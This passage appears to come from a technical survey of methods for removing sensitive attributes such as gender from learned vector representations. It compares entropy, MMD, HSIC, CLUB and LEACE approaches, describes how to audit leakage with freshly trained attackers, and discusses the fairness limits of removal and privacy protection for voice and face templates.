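Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, found similar cycling in a model where the encoder, the classifier and a task predictor had one weight each. With the predictor's weight fixed at zero, the other two weights circled the equilibrium instead of reaching it. Training converged when they changed the classifier's form.

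### Why low accuracy is the wrong goal

A classifier that is always wrong about a binary attribute reveals it completely, since anyone can reverse its answers. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* therefore gives a classifier that always predicts the opposite value the same maximum score for leakage as one that is always right. The encoder should instead make the classifier uncertain. Roy and Boddeti do this by maximizing the entropy of its prediction:

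L = L_r − λ · average of H(q(· | z))

(They replaced the reconstruction error L_r with a loss for predicting task labels.) The classifier still minimizes L_c. The next table compares the two terms for a classifier that assigns the same probability to every person's true gender.

| Probability of the true gender | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
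| 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 4.61 | 0.06 |

The adversarial encoder maximizes cross-entropy, so it favours the last row, where the classifier's output still reveals everyone's gender. Maximizing entropy favours the middle row. *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* (2023) modifies the adversarial loss to keep flipped attributes from leaking in this way.

With three or more classes, cross-entropy also can't always distinguish a completely uncertain prediction from a less uncertain one. Roy and Boddeti compare the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) when the first class is correct. Both have the same cross-entropy, but only the second is completely uncertain.

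Entropy also has an upper limit (0.69 for two classes), while cross-entropy has none. If the vectors have 300 coordinates with variance 1, total collapse adds 300 to the reconstruction error. With the entropy term, collapse can give a lower total loss than leaving the attribute untouched only if λ is above about 430. An adversarial term can in principle outweigh the reconstruction error at any λ, because cross-entropy keeps growing as the classifier becomes more confidently wrong.

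A further advantage is that the encoder's step needs no attribute labels, so it can also use unlabelled vectors. Only the classifier needs labels.

In a test on synthetic clusters, a newly trained attacker predicted the attribute with 63% accuracy after entropy maximization and 70% after adversarial training. On photographs of 38 people under five lighting directions, the attacker predicted the lighting with 40% accuracy after entropy maximization and 57% after adversarial training, and accuracy in recognizing the person was 89% with both. Roy and Boddeti took the adversarial figures for the photographs from an earlier paper, so the attackers may not have been equally strong.

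Entropy maximization still depends on the classifier. The encoder can move codes to where the current classifier is uncertain, even though another classifier can still predict the attribute from them. The entropy term also pushes predictions towards equal probabilities, which is wrong if 70% of the examples are men. Öztürk and colleagues avoid this in TEMPER by training on balanced batches. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes a modified "focal entropy" to reduce the leakage that remains with ordinary entropy terms.

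### Matching distributions and penalizing dependence

Comparing the groups' codes directly avoids the classifier. The variational fair autoencoder, a variational autoencoder with a conditional decoder, adds a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/σ²), which is 1 for identical codes and approaches 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average k between women + average k between men − 2 × average k between a woman and a man

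In the earlier example, women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With σ² = 4, the kernel is 1 for codes at the same corner, 0.37 for neighbouring corners and 0.14 for opposite ones. The average kernel value is 0.57 within each gender and 0.37 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.40, so the penalty detects the difference between the groups even though their averages are equal.

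With unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the groups have identical distributions, in which case even nonlinear attackers do no better than chance. But as with HSIC, shrinking the codes lowers the penalty without removing any information. In the example, multiplying the codes by 0.1 reduces MMD² from 0.40 to 0.0001. A very large σ also lowers the penalty without removing information, while a very small σ makes nearly all pairs look equally dissimilar, so the encoder has little to learn from.

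HSIC, the dependence measure that Simai and colleagues use, extends this idea to any kind of attribute. It adds a second kernel l for the similarity of attribute values:

HSIC = E[k·l] + E[k]·E[l] − 2E[k̄(z)·l̄(c)]

E denotes an average over random pairs of examples in the first two terms and over single examples in the third, where k̄(z) and l̄(c) are one example's average similarity to all examples. If l is 1 for people of the same gender and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² times MMD², where p is the share of women, so for two groups the penalties differ only by this factor. The factor is 1/8 for equal groups but about 640 times smaller if one group makes up 1% of the data. In that case, either the weight λ has to be increased to compensate or the batches have to be balanced. HSIC is most useful for attributes such as age, where l can be larger for ages 30 and 31 than for 30 and 70.

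Both penalties compare all pairs in a batch, about a million for 1,024 examples. In return, there is no second network to train.

HSIC is less suitable for measuring preservation than removal. Obliviator, another recent erasure method, preserves information by maximizing the HSIC between the code and the original vector. Simai and colleagues prove that two codes can have the same HSIC with the original vectors but different mutual information. The two measures are certain to agree only at zero, which is the goal for removal but not for preservation. They therefore use reconstruction error to measure preservation.

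### Bounding the mutual information

Mutual information doesn't change when the encoder rescales the code, and it is zero only if the code and the attribute are independent. It is hard to calculate for codes with many numbers, so methods penalize an upper bound instead. One approach is the compression penalty of Moyer and colleagues, which needs a noisy code but no classifier. Another is the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB):

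L_CLUB = average of log q(C | z) − average of log q(C′ | z)

Here q is a classifier trained to predict the attribute, and C′ is the attribute of another example chosen at random. If the code contains no information about the attribute, the true and random labels fit the code equally well, so the difference is zero.

Suppose the two groups are equal in size and q correctly gives the true gender a probability of 0.9. The first average is log 0.9, and the second is halfway between log 0.9 and log 0.1. The bound is therefore 1.10, while the actual mutual information is 0.37 (both in natural-log units). The bound is loose, but lowering it to zero would remove the attribute.

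CLUB is an upper bound only if q is accurate enough. If the encoder flips the gender coordinate before q has adapted, q gives the true gender a probability of 0.1 and the estimate becomes −1.10. The encoder would then be minimizing the loss by making the classifier reliably wrong, as in adversarial training. CLUB therefore also requires training q often enough that it stays accurate as the encoder changes.

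### A comparison on identity codes

In *TraceDiffusion*, Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026) compared gradient reversal with CLUB while building a synthetic image generator. They needed a code that identifies the person in a photograph but reveals none of 40 attributes, such as hair colour. Their encoder had no decoder, so they relied on a contrastive loss, which pulls together codes of the same person, to preserve information.

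In the table, the attribute score is the average performance of linear attackers on new people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Retrieval is the share of photographs whose nearest neighbour among the codes shows the same person. The CLUB penalty has weight 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Removal term | Numbers in code | Attribute score | Retrieval, new people | Retrieval, training people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
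| None | 512 | 0.890 | 0.808 | 0.771 |
| Gradient reversal | 512 | 0.640 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| CLUB | 512 | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.695 |
| None | 64 | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.777 |
| Gradient reversal | 64 | 0.648 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| CLUB | 64 | 0.678 | 0.755 | 0.737 |
| CLUB, weight 5 | 64 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.534 |
| None | 32 | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.783 |
| CLUB | 32 | 0.640 | 0.718 | 0.733 |
| CLUB, weight 5 | 32 | 0.644 | 0.704 | 0.557 |

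Gradient reversal with a 512-number code and CLUB with a 32-number code reached the same attribute score, 0.640. But gradient reversal reduced retrieval for new people to 0.017, while CLUB kept it at 0.718. Gradient reversal destroyed nearly everything useful in the code, but linear attackers could still predict the attributes better than chance.

The two versions also differ in code size, so comparing them at 64 numbers is fairer. At that size, gradient reversal still collapsed and CLUB did not. A smaller code also helped CLUB, which lowered the attribute score by 0.175 with 32 numbers but by only 0.050 with 512. Dombrowski and colleagues explain that mutual information is hard to estimate in large codes.

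This is good evidence that gradient reversal can fail badly, but not that CLUB is always better. More aggressive CLUB settings also collapsed, with retrieval falling to 0.076 in one 32-number version. Dombrowski and colleagues introduced the CLUB penalty gradually over ten epochs so that the model could first learn to identify people, which may explain part of CLUB's success. A reconstruction term might have made collapse less likely, because nearly identical codes can't be decoded into different vectors. The 0.640 result is still well above chance, and the comparison didn't include nonlinear attackers.

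### Setting the weight

No formula gives the right λ, because it depends on the scale of both losses. For example, many programs average the squared error over the coordinates instead of summing it. For vectors with 300 coordinates, this makes the error 300 times smaller and shifts the useful range of λ by the same factor.

The standard solution is to try a range of weights:

1. Train a separate model for each weight, for example 0, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and repeat each with several random starting points.
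2. Freeze each encoder and train new attackers on its codes. The classifier from training is not a reliable measure of leakage.
3. Measure utility on the intended task, and plot it against leakage.
4. Discard every model that another model beats on both measures. The remaining ones form the trade-off curve.
5. Decide how much leakage is acceptable and choose the model with the highest utility below that limit. Then measure both again on data that played no part in the choice.

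In the table above, raising the CLUB weight from 1 to 5 worsened leakage and retrieval for both 64-number and 32-number codes, so step 4 would discard the higher weight. The best choice would be CLUB with 64 numbers if the highest acceptable attribute score were 0.70, and CLUB with 32 numbers if it were 0.65.

Sometimes the exact weight hardly matters. Dombrowski and colleagues also trained a code to keep the attributes and remove identity, so the attribute score here measures utility. Raising the CLUB weight from 0 to 1 cut identity retrieval from 0.076 to 0.046 and lowered the attribute score from 0.894 to 0.864. Raising it to 50 cut retrieval only to 0.041 and left the attribute score almost unchanged at 0.865.

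For one set of images, Roy and Boddeti ran each experiment five times and kept only the results that no other result beat on both measures. The resulting curve shows what a method can achieve in its best runs. A typical run may be much worse for an unstable method such as adversarial training, so all the runs are worth plotting.

### Which method suits which situation

| Situation | Suitable method | Main risk |
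|---|---|---|
| Recipients use linear models, or existing programs must keep working without retraining | LEACE | Nonlinear leakage |
| Users know the attribute of every vector, including future ones | Oracle LEACE | Nonlinear leakage |
| Recipients may learn the task label, which is correlated with the attribute | Task-conditional LEACE | The task label still reveals something about the attribute |
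| Only word lists are available, with no attribute label for each vector | Orthogonality to a direction | The attribute survives in other directions |
| Recipients use nonlinear models, and the attribute has a few common values | MMD or HSIC with a conditional decoder | Shrinking codes, or a poorly chosen kernel width |
| The attribute is a number, such as age | HSIC with a conditional decoder | Noisy estimates from small batches |
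| Many vectors have no attribute label | Entropy maximization | Leakage that the training classifier misses |
| The code has to hide many attributes at once | CLUB with a small code | Collapse at aggressive settings |
| A noisy code is acceptable, and training a classifier is not practical | Compression penalty with a conditional decoder | Loss of other information |

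## Checking that the attribute is gone

Training adjusts the encoder to improve its own loss, so a good final value of the removal term is weak evidence that the attribute is gone. An audit starts after training has ended:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that it can't adapt to the attackers.
2. Train new attackers of several kinds on the treated vectors, including a linear model and a strong nonlinear one.
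3. Test the attackers on people or items that neither they nor the encoder saw in training.
4. Report the strongest attacker's result beside the result expected by chance.
5. Measure utility on the same treated vectors.
6. Compare leakage and utility with those of a control that only reduces the number of dimensions, without using attribute labels.
7. If the vectors serve a task that is correlated with the attribute, repeat steps 2 to 4 among samples that share a task label.

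### Why the attackers have to be new

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They used a gradient reversal layer to try to hide the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimated from location and dialect. Both values of each attribute were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

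In the test with sentiment and race, the classifier used in training was 49.0% accurate after 50 epochs, which looks like complete removal. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a second classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, another new classifier reached 59.7%.

| Task and hidden attribute | New attacker, no removal | New attacker, after removal | Task accuracy, before and after |
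|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed between about a sixth and three fifths of the attacker's advantage over guessing. New attackers also scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on held-out parts of the training tweets, so the encoder overfitting to those tweets does not seem to explain the remaining leakage. Training against five classifiers at once lowered the leakage of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network no longer learned its main task. No setting worked best for every attribute.

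More recent systems have the same problem. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as the data set a sample came from. The training classifier's predictions became less and less correlated with the true attributes, yet a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered considerable information about them. The regression's accuracy mostly fell, though not steadily, as the adversarial weight increased. In one experiment by Öztürk and colleagues on face vectors, the training classifier never exceeded 51.8% on gender, while a new attacker always reached at least 62.2%.

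### Why one kind of attacker is not enough

Hard debiasing sets the gender component of every neutral word to zero, so an attacker that measured only that component would find no gender information. Gonen and Goldberg therefore used attackers that don't depend on the gender direction. They excluded words such as *mother*, ranked the rest by how strongly they leaned male or female before debiasing, and applied the clustering, neighbour and classifier tests that Yang and Feng later ran on the gender-preserving vectors. The classifier was a nonlinear support vector machine.

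| Test | Google News vectors, before and after hard debiasing | GloVe and GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering by gender | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.25%, 88.88% | 98.65%, 96.53% |
| Neighbours (correlation) | 0.741, 0.686 | 0.773, 0.736 |
| Neighbours, professions | 0.747, 0.606 | 0.820, 0.792 |

Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most pairs of words. They consider the remaining similarities, such as the one between *nurse* and *receptionist*, more dangerous than a link with *she*. A program trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to penalize a few words typical of women's CVs and extend the penalty to similar words, without using any explicitly gendered word.

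Attackers' results can differ even more on vectors from recent image models. He and colleagues applied LEACE to face vectors from four such models and tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other to be removed. They scored attackers by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that an attacker gives a random image with the attribute a higher score than a random image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

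On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear attacker scored exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On new people, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, but small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Someone who tested only with linear attackers would have concluded that the attributes were almost gone.

### New people, chance levels and controls

An attacker trained on labelled photographs of a person can recognize that person in a new photograph and look up their gender, even if the vector contains no other information about gender. Audits therefore have to split the data by person, not by photograph. He and colleagues fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained the attackers on a second group and tested them on a third.

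Separate data also reveal the linear leakage that comes from errors in LEACE's estimates of the groups' averages. For vectors of d numbers and n fitting examples, of which a share p has the attribute, He and colleagues give a rough upper reference for the AUROC that this error allows:

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p))))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 numbers and equal groups, the formula gives 0.55 for 100,000 examples and 0.65 for 10,000. The linear leakage on the face vectors is about what one would expect from estimation error alone.

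Taking the best of several attackers also slightly raises the reported leakage, since the maximum of several noisy results tends to be too high. One remedy is to choose the attacker on validation data and test only that one. To estimate how high a score could get by chance, He and colleagues shuffled the attribute labels in the attackers' training data, repeated the attack many times and took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting scores. The thresholds were 0.523 for the faces and 0.578 for a smaller set of chest X-rays.

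Utility has to be measured on the same treated vectors as leakage, because collapse also brings leakage down to chance, as it did for two of the methods that Öztürk and colleagues tested. They also found that keeping only 22 of the 512 principal components of a face vector lowered gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4% without any attribute labels. A removal method that shrinks the vectors should therefore be credited only with what it achieves beyond such a dimension-only control.

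### When the task reveals the attribute

Leakage is also harder to measure when the attribute correlates with the task, because an attacker can guess the attribute from the task label. Elazar and Goldberg built a dataset in which 80% of the positive tweets were male and 80% of the negative ones were female, so an attacker that worked out the sentiment could guess gender correctly 80% of the time. They avoided this problem by training and testing the attacker on balanced data. He et al. instead look for leakage among samples with the same task label, which they call conditional leakage.

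In the chest X-ray example, a hospital shares the vectors so that others can build detectors for a collapsed lung, but it wants to hide chest tubes, which reveal that a patient has had invasive treatment. In the data set of 19,237 images, a tube is visible in 39% of those with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube. The hospital accepts this but doesn't want the vectors to reveal more about the tube than the diagnosis does.

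A simplified version shows how a test on the whole population can miss conditional leakage. Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a tube and 0 otherwise. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the first number is on average 0.77 higher in images with a tube. LEACE makes the second number constant and removes the difference in the first number's average by subtracting 0.77 from it wherever there is a tube. The table shows the real counts and the resulting first number, leaving out a constant that is the same for every image.

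| Diagnosis | Images with a tube | First number | Images without a tube | First number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 0.23 | 1,943 | 1.00 |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | −0.77 | 15,871 | 0.00 |
| All | 1,423 | 0.11 on average | 17,814 | 0.11 on average |

The averages in the bottom row are equal, so a linear attacker fitted to the whole population can do no better than a constant guess. But within each diagnosis, the values for images with a tube are 0.77 lower, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell exactly which patients have a tube.

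A second common check, whether the attack gets a higher AUROC for the tube than the diagnosis alone, can miss a leak. Ranking images by diagnosis gives an AUROC of 0.886. In the simplified example, ranking all images by the first number gives only 0.78, even though the number reveals the tube completely within each diagnosis. AUROC compares pairs of one image with a tube and one without, and only 20% of these pairs have the same diagnosis. The other 80% mostly measure how well the attacker can tell the diagnoses apart.

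The real vectors passed both checks after LEACE. A linear attacker scored 0.5 on the fitting data, and the strongest attack without the diagnosis scored 0.804. An attacker that also received the diagnosis scored 0.771 among images with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 before LEACE but still well above the luck threshold of 0.578. Vectors from two other image models also leaked the attribute after LEACE, with scores of 0.671 and 0.648.

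On the face vectors, the scores within task groups were between 0.860 and 0.900, and LEACE left at least 91.5% of the original conditional leakage in place. A nonlinear attack on the whole population would have detected nearly all of this leakage, since its scores differed from those within task groups by only about 0.003 on average. Most of the face attributes were only weakly correlated. The separate test within task groups therefore matters mainly when correlations are strong, and the evidence for a realistic case of strong correlation is limited to one pair of labels from one hospital.

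### Removing the attribute within each task group

Task-conditional LEACE uses the LEACE formula with a different projection P. For each task label y, He and colleagues calculate c_y, the covariance between the vector and the attribute among samples with that label. P projects onto the space spanned by Wc₀ and Wc₁, where W is the whitening matrix, so the method removes up to two directions instead of one.

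In the simplified example, the method keeps the first number and replaces the second with the share of cases with that diagnosis that have a tube, 0.39 or 0.01, so the vector then reveals only the diagnosis. The next table gives AUROCs for the real X-ray vectors.

| Prediction | Untreated | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
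| Tube, same diagnosis, strongest attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

For linear detectors, the new method avoids about three quarters of the utility loss that LEACE causes, with about the same conditional leakage. Neural networks lose little utility with either method, so the new method mostly benefits recipients who use linear models.

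The method gives up linear guardedness over the whole population, so the score of the attack without the diagnosis rises from 0.804 to 0.857. An ordinary audit would rate it as the leakier method, although the additional leakage comes from the diagnosis. The fitted formula applies to new images without any labels, but fitting it requires enough images in all four combinations of diagnosis and tube status. Only about 100 of the fitting images showed a tube but no collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions accurately. In images without a collapsed lung, the linear attacker scored 0.651 after this method and 0.608 after LEACE. The first score fell to 0.502 when He and colleagues fitted the method on the same images they released.

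Nonlinear leakage remains high, with a score of 0.767. The method also helps little when the task and attribute are weakly correlated. Across all 85 pairs of face attributes, its advantage for linear models was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage was clear only in the most strongly correlated third of the pairs.

Another removal method increased conditional leakage. It uses each image's true tube status to subtract the difference between the groups' averages, much as Oracle LEACE does. On the X-ray vectors, this raised a neural network's score within diagnoses from 0.877 to 0.944. In the simplified example, if the vector contained only the diagnosis, subtracting 0.77 from the vector of every image with a tube would produce exactly the numbers in the table of counts. This would add tube status to vectors that had not contained it.

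### What a low reconstruction error shows

With a conditional decoder, a low reconstruction error means that the code and the attribute together are enough to rebuild the original vector. This is not evidence that the attribute was removed from the code, which is why the guarantee by Simai and colleagues also requires the code to be independent of the attribute. With an ordinary decoder, a very low error suggests that the attribute is still in the code, because removing it would have raised the error.

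Giving a conditional decoder the wrong attribute value can reveal attribute information left in the code. Suppose the original vector has a gender coordinate of +1 and the decoder receives "male", which should produce −1. If the decoder still returns +1, it must be getting gender from the code. If it returns −1, it is using the value it was given, but the code might still contain gender information that the decoder ignores.

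A low reconstruction error is also limited evidence that the representation is still useful, because losing a coordinate with variance 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the error, even if the intended task depends on that coordinate.

### Why an attacker at chance is not proof

A successful attacker proves that the vectors contain information about the attribute. If the attribute has two equally common values, guessing gives an average log loss of 0.69. If an attacker's loss on new data is 0.50, the vectors contain at least 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats of information about the attribute, or 0.28 bits. If the attacker's loss is 0.69, this lower bound is zero, so the result doesn't show whether the attribute is gone.

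An attacker may fail to recover the attribute for reasons unrelated to its removal. It may be linear when the attribute is stored nonlinearly, or it may have too few examples. Poorly scaled inputs can also cause failure. Öztürk and colleagues trained a deep network on nearly identical face vectors without first rescaling them, and it assigned every photograph to the majority class. A report of a successful audit should therefore list which attackers failed, how much data they had and whether they knew the task label.

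### Whether removal makes decisions fairer

If a code is truly independent of gender, any decision based only on that code selects women and men at equal rates. Elazar and Goldberg prove this property, called demographic parity. Even with balanced data, however, such a decision can violate equality of odds, which requires equal selection rates among people with the same true outcome. Elazar and Goldberg mistakenly argue that it cannot. Suppose half the women and half the men are qualified. A program accepts 90% of qualified men and 10% of unqualified men, but 60% of qualified women and 40% of unqualified women. It accepts 50% of each gender, so its decisions are independent of gender, but it accepts qualified women much less often than qualified men. In their proof, Elazar and Goldberg wrongly infer from equal overall selection rates that the rates among qualified people and among unqualified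 people must also be equal.

When the true outcome is more common in one group, the two goals conflict. He and colleagues prove that a code independent of the attribute can't support informative predictions that satisfy equality of odds. In the X-rays, before LEACE, a linear detector distinguished collapsed lungs treated with a tube from images with neither condition with an AUROC of 0.949, and untreated ones with 0.886. After LEACE, the scores were 0.614 and 0.808, so treated patients became harder to diagnose than untreated ones. He and colleagues suggest that removing race or sex from medical vectors could similarly hide real differences in how common a disease is.

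Linear guardedness gives even weaker protection. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a linear classifier with two possible outputs can't reveal the removed attribute. With more outputs, the predictions can reveal it completely. In the example with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at the other two corners, a linear classifier can assign a different profession to each corner, and each person's gender can then be inferred from their predicted profession.

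Experiments have also found that reducing bias in vectors does not reliably make decisions fairer. *Fair Enough* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that found no reliable correlation between the two. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) tested several ways of reducing gender bias inside language models that then classified biographies by profession. None of them alone significantly narrowed the gap between how often the classifier recognized women's and men's professions. Deleting or swapping gendered words in the classifier's training data did narrow it significantly, and combining this with a change to the language model worked best.

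Other results are more favourable. One of the methods in *How Far Can It Go?* significantly improved a different measure, counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a decision stays the same when only the person's gender changes. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that the early negative results came mainly from static word vectors and from tasks unlike the decisions language models now support. Its review of later work found a weak link between internal bias and biased outputs when researchers trained the model further for a task, but a stronger one when they gave it instructions in a prompt or had it write summaries.

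In face recognition, before removal, women's vectors produced false matches (two different people accepted as the same person) at 1.35 times the average rate across the two groups, and men's at 0.74 times. With the version of TEMPER that Öztürk and colleagues chose for this comparison, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.96. But the system also missed more genuine matches in both groups, and it still missed more for women (7.8%) than for men (4.5%).

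## Hiding sex or ethnicity in stored voice and face templates

When someone enrols in a voice or face recognition system, a network turns the recording or photograph into a vector, which the system stores as the person's template. To verify the person later, the system computes a new vector and accepts it if it is similar enough to the template. Anyone who steals or receives the templates can also use a classifier to infer sex, ethnicity and other attributes from them, although nobody trained the network to record these attributes.

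It is easier to keep the recognition network and transform its vectors afterwards than to retrain it without the attribute, because retraining would change every vector and everyone would have to enrol again. Since a person's identity determines their recorded sex, no transformation can hide sex completely from someone who can identify the person. The realistic aim is to stop an attacker who has labelled templates of some people from inferring the sex of others. Öztürk and colleagues point out that this does not protect a person whose labelled template the attacker has. The attacker can match that template with the stored one, and will succeed as often as ordinary verification does.

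A verification system can accept an impostor or reject the right person, and a stricter similarity threshold makes the first error rarer and the second more common. The voice studies below report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two errors are equally common. The face study sets the threshold so that the system accepts one in 1,000 impostor comparisons, and reports the true match rate, which is the share of genuine comparisons the system accepts.

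### A voice decoder with a setting for sex

In *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*, Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020) work with x-vectors, a widely used voice representation. Their single-layer encoder compresses the x-vector to 128 numbers. A single-layer conditional decoder takes these numbers and w, the probability that the speaker is female. During training, a classifier they had already trained on untreated vectors supplies w.

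A second classifier learns to predict sex from the code, in alternation with the autoencoder. The autoencoder minimizes

L = average of (1 − cos(x̂, x)) − average of log(1 − q)

where q is the probability that the second classifier gives to the speaker's true sex. The first part is the reconstruction error, measured by the angle between the two vectors. The second part is lowest when the classifier is confidently wrong, so it has the same weakness as other adversarial losses.

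After training, the user releases the decoder's output with w set to 0.5 for everyone. Ideally, the released vector would give no evidence of the speaker's sex, so an attacker who thought a caller had a 30% chance of being a woman would still think so after seeing it. Noé and colleagues considered setting w to the attacker's prior belief, but nobody knows that number, so they chose 0.5 as a neutral value. Because w is also a probability during training, the decoder is trained on some values between 0 and 1, but probably few near 0.5, since the classifier that supplies w can tell the sexes apart in almost all recordings.

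The next table gives results for speakers not used in training. An AUROC of 50% is chance. The third column shows the strongest evidence about the speaker's sex from any single recording, as a likelihood ratio.

| Vectors | AUROC for sex | Strongest evidence | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.09% | about 3,500 to 1 | 1.72% |
| Reconstructed with the speaker's own w | 97.29% | about 3,600 to 1 | 2.89% |
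| Reconstructed with w = 0.5 | 55.23% | about 2.5 to 1 | 2.36% |

Using each speaker's own w puts sex information back into the vectors, but verification is worse than when w is 0.5 for everyone. So setting w to 0.5 can't explain why the error rate rose above 1.72%. Noé and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to reconstruction error, and suggest that comparing voices needs little information about sex.

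Their comparison does not show where the reconstruction error comes from, though. Compressing the vector to 128 numbers probably loses some detail. The adversarial training may also remove voice features correlated with sex, and a single probability can't restore them. Testing an autoencoder trained without the second classifier would have separated these two causes, but Noé and colleagues do not report one.

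The AUROC of 55.23% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Noé and colleagues did not train a new attacker on the treated vectors. They used a classifier trained on original vectors, apparently the same one that supplied w. The decoder had learned to produce vectors that fit this classifier's probabilities, so the classifier would naturally give probabilities near 0.5 for vectors decoded at 0.5. Another classifier might do better. On average, each coordinate of a treated vector still shares 0.019 bits of information with the speaker's sex, a tenth of the original 0.190 bits, and an attacker could combine hundreds of coordinates. Noé and colleagues acknowledge that someone with treated vectors and the true labels might be able to train a classifier that recovers the sex.

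### Adding noise to the voice code

Chouchane, Kerenciler and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Adversarial Auto-Encoder to Protect Gender in Voice Biometrics*, tried a similar autoencoder on vectors from ECAPA-TDNN, a newer voice network. It hid almost no gender information, since a classifier still recognized gender with an AUROC of 98.45%. The equal error rate rose from 1.1% for untreated vectors to 1.86%.

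Chouchane and colleagues suspect that gender is harder to remove from the newer vectors because they represent voices better. The decoder may also contribute. In their version it receives only the code, not the speaker's gender, so keeping gender in the code improves the reconstruction. The decoder can also amplify any trace of gender that the training classifier missed, and the user releases the decoder's output.

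Their solution is to add noise to the code in three steps:

1. If the absolute values of the code's 64 numbers add up to more than C = 18.35, scale the code down until they add up to C. This value is the median sum during training.
2. Add random noise to each number, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 2C/ε. The factor 2C is the largest possible difference between two codes after the first step.
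3. Pass the noisy code to the decoder and, during training, to the classifier.

A smaller ε means more noise. With ε = 15, the scale is 36.7/15 = 2.45, which is also the average size of the noise. After the first step, the numbers in a code average at most 18.35/64 = 0.29 in size, so the noise in a typical coordinate is more than eight times as large as the signal. The decoder can recover information only by combining many coordinates.

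This noise provides a formal guarantee called local differential privacy. For any two input vectors, no output is more than e^ε times as likely for one as for the other. The guarantee holds against any attacker, including one trained on treated vectors, and decoding can't weaken it. At ε = 15, however, an output could in principle be e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as likely for a particular woman as for a particular man, so the guarantee alone gives little protection.

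Chouchane and colleagues varied the noise separately in training and at release.

| Noise in training | Noise at release | AUROC for gender | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.45% | 1.86% |
| ε = 15 | None | 55% | 8.1% |
| ε = 15 | ε = 15 | 50% | about 28% |
| ε = 15 | ε = 35 | 55% | about 10% |
| ε = 20 | ε = 40 | 68% | about 10% |

The version with the best balance, in the second row, adds no noise at release, so it has no formal guarantee. Adding the full noise reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance but makes verification nearly useless. At ε = 35 verification is tolerable again, but the guarantee then allows a likelihood ratio of more than a quadrillion. When the model was trained without noise, adding even a small amount at release quickly destroyed the useful information, so the decoder evidently has to be trained with noise.

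The attacker was again a classifier trained only on untreated vectors. Properly measuring how much gender information the 8.1% version leaks would require training a new attacker on its output.

### Leaving out the noise at release

An experiment on faces shows why the missing attacker matters. Öztürk and colleagues trained a variant of TEMPER, their method for face vectors, in which the encoder had to confuse a gender classifier that received the code with noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.135 in each coordinate. The released template was the same code without the noise. The table shows how much the noise-free code varied between photographs and how accurately different classifiers predicted gender.

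| Removal weight λ | Typical standard deviation of a code coordinate | Training classifier | New attacker, noisy code | New attacker, released template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.273 | 51.8% | 75.6% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 0.107 | 50.1% | 59.9% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 50.0% | 50.9% | 62.2% |

As λ increased, the encoder shrank the code until it was much smaller than the noise, so even a new attacker could learn little from the noisy code. The released template still revealed gender because it has no noise and the system scales it to length 1, which undoes the shrinking.

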